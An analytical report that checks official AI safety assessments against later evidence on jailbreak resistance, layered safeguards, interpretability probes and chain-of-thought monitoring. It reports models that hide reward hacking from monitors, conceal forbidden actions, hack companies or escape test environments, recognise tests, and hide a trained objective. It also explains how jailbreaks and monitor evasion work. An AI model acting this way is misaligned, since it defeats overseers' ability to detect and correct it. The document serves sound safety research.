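Calibrated language makes statements easier to test, but readers may still misunderstand it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, studied how people understood the IPCC's scale, on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

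Researchers paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community $10 each to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. They had altered four of the sentences so that each probability term appeared equally often. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability its authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant. One group had no guidance, and another could consult the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

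A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, while the IPCC's upper limit is 10%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentences helped more. It reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, still above the limit.

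Some sentences contained double negatives, which might have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. A bigger limitation is that 60% of participants were students, and ministers' advisers may read more carefully than students.

However, a much larger survey found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) covers almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they again understood the terms better when numbers appeared beside them. The scale itself was part of the problem. In the Australian and British samples, about 40% of readings agreed with definitions based on ordinary American usage, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions. AI assessors have no established scale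 to protect, so they could start with definitions that match ordinary usage and print the numbers every time.

Reading probability phrases as closer to even odds than assessors meant can make a safety method seem more or less effective than they intended. Many readers would overestimate the chances assessors had in mind if a filter was described as "very unlikely" to stop a determined attacker, and underestimate them if it was described as "very likely" to stop a casual one.

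Budescu and colleagues also advise authors to define an event before attaching a probability to it. Their example is an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, where readers may disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. "Reliably prevent" is similarly ambiguous. Two experts could both give it a probability of 20%, even if one takes "reliably" to mean failing once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a million.

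### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a report gives a probability of 80% to the statement "no method will reliably prevent unsafe outputs by the end of 2026". The report would need to say what counts as reliable, perhaps that independent attackers succeed fewer than ten times in 10,000 attempts. One common way to score the forecast is by its squared error, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false:

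$$(p - o)^2$$

A forecaster who gives a statement an 80% probability has an error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it proves true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it proves false. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. A report that says only that methods are "limited" gives no probability, so nobody can score it.

A single score is weak evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts should be wrong one time in five. Over many such forecasts, that forecaster would average 0.16, while someone who claimed 99% certainty about the same events would average about 0.20. Exaggerating one's confidence therefore makes the score worse in the long run, and so does understating it as 50%.

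Assessors can attach numbers to statements about the present, such as an estimated range for how often today's filters fail, and later tests of the same filters can check them. This applies even to the January 2025 report, whose writers could object that they weren't making forecasts because it described itself as a snapshot of current understanding. The February 2026 edition already includes forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and assessors could commission similar forecasts for safety methods.

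### Fair when written

New evidence can make a statement out of date without showing that it was a mistake. This happened to parts of the January 2025 report before it came out. After the writers had stopped taking evidence, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, too late to be included in the chapters. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He advised people to read the risk assessments with this in mind.

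The statement that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" also refers to methods that existed in late 2024. A method invented in 2026 can't refute it, but an older one could if later tests showed that it had worked reliably all along. Favourable statements should be judged the same way. If a new kind of attack defeats today's filters next year, it will still have been fair to say that the filters stopped the attacks known at the time, but not that they would go on stopping attacks.

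### What later evidence can answer

Later evidence can show that an assessment misjudged a method, but it usually can't show why. An overly generous sentence might result from consensus drafting, company influence or an ordinary error, and a failed safeguard looks the same in each case. Evidence about the methods can, however, answer three questions:

- Do safeguards against misuse hold when skilled attackers keep trying? If independent testers found that attacks were succeeding more often, the assessments' claim of improvement would be in trouble.
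- Can people rely on interpretability, including the reading of a model's written reasoning, to find hidden problems? Low and stable error rates on models that the researchers hadn't chosen themselves would show that the assessments' caution is out of date.
- Can testing and training give assurance that a model will behave safely in real use? The best evidence would compare what developers predicted before release with what their models did afterwards.

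## How safeguards against misuse have held up

The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report stated that methods for training models to resist attacks had continued to improve and that combining safeguards strengthens overall protection. Later evidence supports the first statement for the best-defended models. It also supports the second, but mainly because that statement includes no estimate of how large the benefit is. Protection varies so much between models that neither statement is a good guide to a particular system.

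### Ten attempts and fifty

For the first statement, Bengio and colleagues relied on a chart of how often prompt-injection attackers succeeded within ten attempts against models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate had been falling slightly but was still about half. They also cited a crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

If attempts are independent, a 50% success rate over ten of them (about 6.7% per attempt) grows quickly with persistence. Fifty attempts are five runs of ten, and the attacker has an even chance of failing in each run, so the chance of at least one success is

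$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts would therefore stop only about 3% of attackers who try fifty times.

This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that every attempt succeeds against half of the targets and none succeeds against the other half. Attackers would again succeed about half the time within ten attempts, but making fifty attempts wouldn't raise that rate. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, and a single ten-attempt figure doesn't show where. Developers could help by publishing success rates for several numbers of attempts.

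### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) provided a more independent check a month later. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. In two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

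The experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The newer safeguards slowed attackers down, but once jailbroken, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The UK government announced these results as "huge strides" and a "roughly 40-fold improvement", but they compare only two systems. Part of the difference arose because the expert could use a publicly known weakness in the first test but had to develop a new attack in the second. Seven hours is also only one working day. If someone shares a universal jailbreak, the next attacker may need hardly any time to use it until the developer fixes the flaw. The speed of such fixes therefore matters too, and the institute gives faster fixes as one reason for the progress, along with safety training and real-time monitoring.

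Progress was also uneven. Some recent systems could still be bypassed with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A government that heard only the biological result would greatly overestimate the safeguards against other harmful content.

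More capable models were not much better protected in a public attack competition, where scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to developers' effort. This complicates the UN panel's warning that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with capabilities, because it suggests that the pace depends largely on how much effort companies are willing to make.

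The institute has ties to the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, but it ran its own attacks, so its results are much better evidence of a trend than developers' self-reported figures.

### The results of 2026

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak a less reassuring measure of a system's safeguards, because an attack that takes a person all day to find by hand may take very little of their time when software does the searching.

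In June, a US directive made Anthropic disable two models, three days after the public release of one of them, Fable 5. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* attributes the directive to a cybersecurity jailbreak. The restrictions ended on 30 June, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". So a heavily defended model had a serious weakness at launch, which Anthropic largely fixed within three weeks. However, the 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure how well the model would resist new ones.

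A month later, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, $58 covered every domain tested, and $24 covered cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000.

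However, Penligent, a security company, points to a statement in OpenAI's own documentation that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing up to the model's launch. Some of those attacks took only hours, although the testers had much more access than an ordinary user. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known kinds of attack and simulated someone making little effort, while the institute used experts who could adapt to what they saw. FAR.AI also found that, for some models, human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

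The largest improvements are in OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes results from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, prompt injection succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

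If attempts are again assumed to be independent, these rates correspond to about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for its predecessor, or about 26% and 65% after fifty attempts. Both fifty-attempt figures are well below the 97% implied by the November 2025 figure, but the attacks were different, so the comparison is rough.

Two features of the tests are reasons to discount the gains somewhat. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, months before either model's release, so the attackers had little chance to tailor them to Astra. For some of its own jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it says it therefore expects those earlier models to score lower. A newer model has an advantage in such a test even if new attacks would work as well on it as on the earlier models. OpenAI did take half of the prompts from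 an attacker that it hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise them. It also ran the tests without its production filters, so the public product should be harder to break than these scores suggest.

The trend isn't uniform even among leading developers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. (Mythos 5 is the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic offers to trusted organisations.) Anthropic had disclosed the decline, but Simula complains that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar declines. The November 2025 statement describes the general direction correctly, but a buyer can't assume that the newest model is the safest.

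### How much do layers add?

If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, together they let through 0.1% if they fail independently and 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Real filters are unlikely to match either extreme.

Suppose that one attack in a hundred exploits a weakness that all three filters share, and that the filters fail independently on everything else. To miss 10% overall, each must miss about 9.1% of the other attacks. The share that gets past all three is then

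$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.091^3 \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1%. A weakness that affects only 1% of attacks lets through more than ten times as many as one would expect from independent filters. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would barely help, so a developer would do better to look for the weakness.

In all these cases the three filters together do at least as well as one filter alone, so the statement that combining safeguards "strengthens overall protection" is very hard to refute, but policymakers need to know by how much. Bengio and colleagues did mention research in which sophisticated attacks designed to break each layer got through several layers. They also acknowledged that people can remove or forge watermarks, one of the tools in their last technical layer, with relatively simple processing.

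Some evidence suggests that layering safeguards helps in practice. The UK AI Security Institute saw the largest improvements in safeguards after companies had added layers, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the resistance of the two models that withstood attack to more than a year of investment in layered defences. But companies were also improving individual safeguards over the same period. Separating the two effects would require running the same attacks with each layer switched off in turn.

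Some safeguards respond to a user's behavior over repeated attempts. OpenAI combines refusals and classifiers with later detection of misuse, and applies stricter settings to accounts that it considers risky. With a 6.7% chance of success per attempt, an attacker suspended after five attempts would have about a 29% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 97% over fifty attempts. The benefit would be smaller if attackers can easily open new accounts, but a test that counts only blocked prompts would miss it.

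Adding layers of safeguards can also block more harmless requests, which attack success rates don't show. A classifier can catch more attacks by blocking anything remotely suspicious. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than its previous models, which means blocking more harmless requests to be more confident of stopping harmful ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 legitimate requests, over 100 for every attack it stopped. A company might accept that for biology but not for ordinary programming. According to OpenAI, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones, which is better evidence of progress than either result would be alone.

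### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer loses control of most safeguards. The UN panel holds that developers of these models can mitigate almost no misuse. The institute explains that users can easily remove a model's trained refusals and disable any monitoring around it, and that the developer can't repair downloaded copies. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

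Bengio and colleagues describe "unlearning" methods designed to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover, even after a model is modified, but other researchers reversed them with fewer than 100 training examples. Outside the laboratory, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The main exception is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, the approach of *Deep Ignorance* (2025). If a user stripped away such a model's refusals, it would still know little about the forbidden subject. Bengio and colleagues wrote that filtering can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly, and that it may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones like offensive text. This is plausible because specialist knowledge comes from fewer sources than insults,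 which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

Data filtering is still far from mature. Developers can't easily confirm that they have removed every dangerous passage from a large dataset, and filtering can't stop people who get the missing information elsewhere. A month after the update, the institute described the evidence as early and said it was unclear how targeted and effective the technique would be in practice.

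The UN panel's claim is roughly right about safeguards that developers add after training, but too sweeping about what they can do before it. Filtering training data seems most promising in biology. It is less attractive for preventing cyberattacks, because they draw on the same coding skills that make a model valuable, and few companies would want to remove those.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed models in cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would therefore keep a given cyber capability from most attackers for only about half a year. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can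 prepare. If the gap keeps shrinking, defenders could have less time to prepare even as safeguards on closed models improve.

### Safeguards that companies don't use

A safeguard that works well in tests protects nobody if a company hasn't switched it on. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that this is common among public products. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers already had defences against it in production. The low cost of breaking Grok 4.5 is therefore poor evidence of how mature the best methods are, and better evidence of how many of them its developer had adopted.

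Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI has warned of the same problem inside companies. He said they run models internally before much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune, October). Chan considered this a possible factor in recent incidents but didn't name one.

Gioino relates more specific statements from the companies themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic likewise said that the tests in which its models hacked three companies had lacked the monitoring and classifiers that protect the public versions. These incidents therefore can't show whether the missing safeguards would have worked.

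A company testing how dangerous a model could be has a legitimate reason to switch safeguards off, because a filter that blocks the model's answers would hide what the company is trying to measure. But the test environment then has to contain the model without the filter, and in these cases it failed to.

OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. It now encrypts Astra's stored versions, monitors all internal use in which the model has access to tools, and alerts staff who can stop the work. It also paused projects that didn't comply. These changes are substantial but recent. According to Gioino, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment later in September, after publishing the system card, and paused training for the second time in three months.

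Some customers also get weaker safeguards by design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This is a reasonable way to help defenders, but it makes vetting applicants an important safeguard, and a jailbreak test of Fable doesn't measure how well the vetting works.

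### Which critics the record favours

This evidence gives little reason to think that official assessments oversell safeguards. The November update reported the 50% success rate directly after its claim of improvement, and the UK institute's tests confirmed both the progress and the remaining weakness. The January 2025 judgment that no current method reliably prevents unsafe outputs has also held up, since expert testers have consistently broken the systems they examined.

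The criticism that official assessments are too pessimistic is stronger than it was in 2025, but only for a few closed models. FAR.AI's low-effort attacks failed against two of the four models it tested, so "no method is reliable" leaves out a real difference in how much protection people get. Narayanan and Kapoor's description of refusal training as "extremely brittle" fits open-weight models well, but it seems too strong for Astra if OpenAI's figures hold up against new attacks.

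Tucker and colleagues were right to ask how assessors correct for evidence from developers. Comparisons that use attacks written for older models can make new ones look more resistant than they are, and Simula's complaint shows that a company can disclose bad news without drawing much attention to it. But correcting for these problems would probably change the size of the reported improvement more than its direction, since the independent tests also found progress.

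The record best supports Dobbe, who argued that safety depends on the whole system and the organisation around it. The difference between a $58 model and a $14,000 model came largely from defences that one developer had installed and another had not, and the break-ins during testing happened while companies had switched off safeguards. An assessment that rated only the methods could have rated each one correctly and still missed both problems.

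## How interpretability and the reading of model reasoning have held up

The official assessments were cautious about interpretability. Bengio and colleagues called it "severely limited" in January 2025, and in February 2026 they still reported little use in production and disagreement about its promise. The UN panel expected "mature interpretability tools" in the medium term but didn't say when the medium term ends, so nobody can check the forecast.

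Later evidence mostly supports this caution about explaining a model as a whole. The caution looks excessive for the narrower task of detecting one specified thing in a model's internal activity, which at least two companies now do in products. A model's written reasoning is often informative, but training can make it much less so, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

### A classifier that asks about honesty

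Besides chain of thought, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives one example of interpretability, a classifier that predicts whether a model is being honest, and cites a single paper for it.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To build a classifier, researchers run the model on examples for which they know the right answer, save the activations from one layer, and train a much smaller program to predict the answer from them. The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation $x_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

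$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

The paper the panel cites, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), used a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They collected thousands of true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and had two fairly small models read them. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

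This mainly tests whether a classifier can tell that a statement is true, not whether a model is honest. A model that reads the sentence "Zinc is a gas" isn't lying, and a model that repeats a popular myth it has absorbed is honest but wrong. A test of honesty needs cases in which a model asserts something it internally represents as false. The panel's description therefore goes further than its source, although the paper's title makes that an easy mistake. This point comes from comparing the panel's sentence with the paper, and Tucker and colleagues, Ottenheimer and Salvaggio don't mention it in their criticisms of the panel.

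Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) criticised the method itself in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained classifiers of this kind on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The classifiers often failed, which suggests that they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

The panel could have cited better evidence. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter model in situations where it actually deceived someone, for instance by concealing insider trading. Their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. They still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

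One reason for their caution is that when deception is rare, most of the probe's alarms would be false. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 responses the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but would also flag about 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. That might be acceptable if a second, more resource-intensive check follows each alarm, but an alarm alone would be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying.

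### Why written reasoning is different evidence

A model's chain of thought may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from text about arithmetic and separately developed its own way of adding.

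That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand has a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%, so someone who read just the reasoning would usually have missed the real reason for the answer.

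For this reason many researchers keep the two kinds of evidence apart. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued for this separation in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, and found that about a quarter of a large sample of recent papers treated chain of thought as an interpretability technique. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, was one of the co-authors. Their objection applies to the panel's category, but they published it a year before the panel's report, so it can't have been aimed at the report.

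The panel correctly required that the reasoning be faithful and legible, so its category is more confusing than false. The confusion matters because the methods fail differently. Training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, while a classifier can fail because the cases it is used on differ from its training examples. A good result for one method is therefore little evidence that the other works.

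### Simpler tools beat sparse autoencoders

The best-known setback for interpretability concerns sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would turn a model's activations into a readable list of concepts. Individual activations are hard to interpret because the same one may respond to several unrelated things, such as French text and legal citations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $f$, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. It then tries to reconstruct the original activations from that list. In a common version, training minimises

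$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises using many features at once. If the training works well, a single feature may respond to one recognisable idea, like bridges or flattery.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike the prompts in the training data. A linear probe on the model's original activations was nearly perfect. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. One that combined about 20 features could fit the training examples but did less well on unfamiliar prompts.

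A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction had apparently lost relevant information. The team decided to give this research lower priority. A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had tested autoencoder features on 113 classification datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

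These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors. They are weaker evidence against using them for discovery, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of its target, which researchers can't supply if they don't know what is wrong with a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI investigated why a model trained on bad advice in one narrow field started to misbehave in others. They compared the model's features before and after the training and found one that largely controlled the effect. This feature was associated with morally questionable characters, and the autoencoder had not been trained to find it specifically.

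The field's leaders drew very different conclusions. In April 2025, a month after the DeepMind team announced its change of direction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Bengio and colleagues mentioned this kind of disagreement without describing it. The 2027 deadline has nearly arrived, and no published error rate comes close to showing that Anthropic will meet it. Nothing in this research supports Andreessen Horowitz's earlier claim that the "black box" problem was solved.

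### A hidden objective that researchers found

The most cited evidence on the optimistic side is an experiment that Anthropic also published in March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it.

Researchers trained a model to please reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their mistakes. They invented 52 such mistakes, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a set of habits. It also learned not to admit to this aim when asked.

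Four teams had three days to investigate a model whose aim they didn't know. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

This is a real success, since the aim was subtle and the teams didn't know what they were looking for. But the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams used sparse autoencoders alongside ordinary searches of the training data, which described the aim in plain English. The number of trials is also tiny. A method that worked only half the time would have a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three trials, and all the teams examined the same model.

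A much larger test has since produced a more mixed result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only required talking to the model, especially those that generated varied prompts. Some tools that did well by themselves didn't help once the agent had to decide how to use them.

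Models trained on made-up documents were also easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. The model in the March 2025 experiment learned about its aim from such documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases. Even *AuditBench* uses behaviours that researchers planted. Nobody knows whether an aim that developed by accident during normal training would be easier or harder to find.

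Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown interpretability to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. For auditing, *AuditBench* supports their claim.

### Interpretability in releases and products

Companies have started using interpretability before releasing models. In its September 2025 alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to recognising tests and found that the model misbehaved more often. In April 2026 Anthropic described using interpretability more directly on Mythos Preview. Early versions of that model had occasionally taken forbidden actions and hidden the evidence, and features related to concealment were active while they did so. This helped researchers distinguish deliberate concealment from confusion when the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.

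In both cases, interpretability provided information that the outputs alone didn't. But the assessors already had suspicious behaviour to examine or a specific idea to test, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. Because a developer can't count what its tools missed, regulators still lack the miss rate they need to interpret a clean result.

Progress in interpretability is easier to measure in products. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that their research had informed probes that detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short conversations often failed on very long ones, so they had to redesign them. The same month, Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers++, a jailbreak defence that uses linear probes as a first check, which takes little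 compute, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more thorough check. False alarms from the probes do little harm because they only trigger the second check.

These announcements came after the February 2026 report stopped taking evidence, so its statement that interpretability was little used in production was fair when written but out of date in one respect when published. How far out of date depends on what counts as interpretability. An engineer can use a probe to detect that a conversation is probably about making a weapon without learning anything about how the model reasons. The tools that have reached products have the most modest aim, for which companies can collect labelled examples and measure errors.

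### How much "promising" depends on training

The UN panel calls chain of thought promising, citing *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from rival companies, universities and government. Bengio co-wrote this paper too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons why written reasoning can reveal bad intentions. On a hard problem, a model has to write out intermediate steps because it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word, so the text serves as its working memory. On easier problems, it tends to write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to.

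The first reason holds up much better than the second. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks too hard to do without written reasoning and tried to get them to hide what they were doing. The models succeeded only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. This result also makes the experiment with hints less discouraging, because a model can use a hint without written reasoning but would probably need some to plan a complicated attack.

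Korbak and colleagues describe the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning as "new and fragile" in their subtitle, but the panel emphasized the hope more than the fragility. Korbak and colleagues warn that reasoning could become less readable if developers reward or punish what it contains, or if new kinds of model reason in numbers instead of words. They recommend that developers measure how well monitoring works for each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it.

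*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested whether reading a model's reasoning can expose reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program skip the tests it should pass. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored the reasoning of a stronger one as it worked on coding tasks. It caught 95% of the hacks, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then trained the stronger model with a penalty whenever the monitor flagged a hack. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more of it the model kept hacking and stopped mentioning its intention in its reasoning.

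Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a similar result that was unplanned. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

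If the 26% increase in signs of hacking means that there were 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks would have become about four times as common, and even a monitor that understood every word of the reasoning would have gone from missing 11 hacks to missing 46. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop and concluded that the model was behaving much better. The estimated number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, so it may also have started describing them more briefly or in different terms.

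In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the scoring system, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. But these were small runs, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a production model.

The panel could still be right to call chain of thought promising, since most of the hacks were still visible at the end. Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But the result does show that the method's promise depends on how the model is trained, and that the training can go wrong without anyone intending it. A regulator who hears that a monitor caught 95% of hacks in one model should therefore ask what pressure the developer put on the next model's reasoning. Fewer alarms could mean fewer hacks or hacks that are less visible in the reasoning, and only an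 independent check of the model's actions, like Google's count of suspicious solutions, can show which.

Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for similar instructions about its final answer. This is good news for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request would probably also struggle to disguise it. But Cheng pointed out in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had much greater control than other models, including newer ones, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

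## Whether testing and training can assure safe behaviour

The official assessments make three statements about assurance, meaning good grounds to expect that a model will behave safely once people use it. Bengio's team wrote in January 2025 that no current method reliably prevents unsafe actions, and that computer scientists can't offer guarantees. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that tests before release don't reliably predict risk in real use. Later evidence supports all three statements. Newer models behave much better in some tests, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would hold outside those tests.

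### Models that recognise a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, covering both tests and real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models were also far better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

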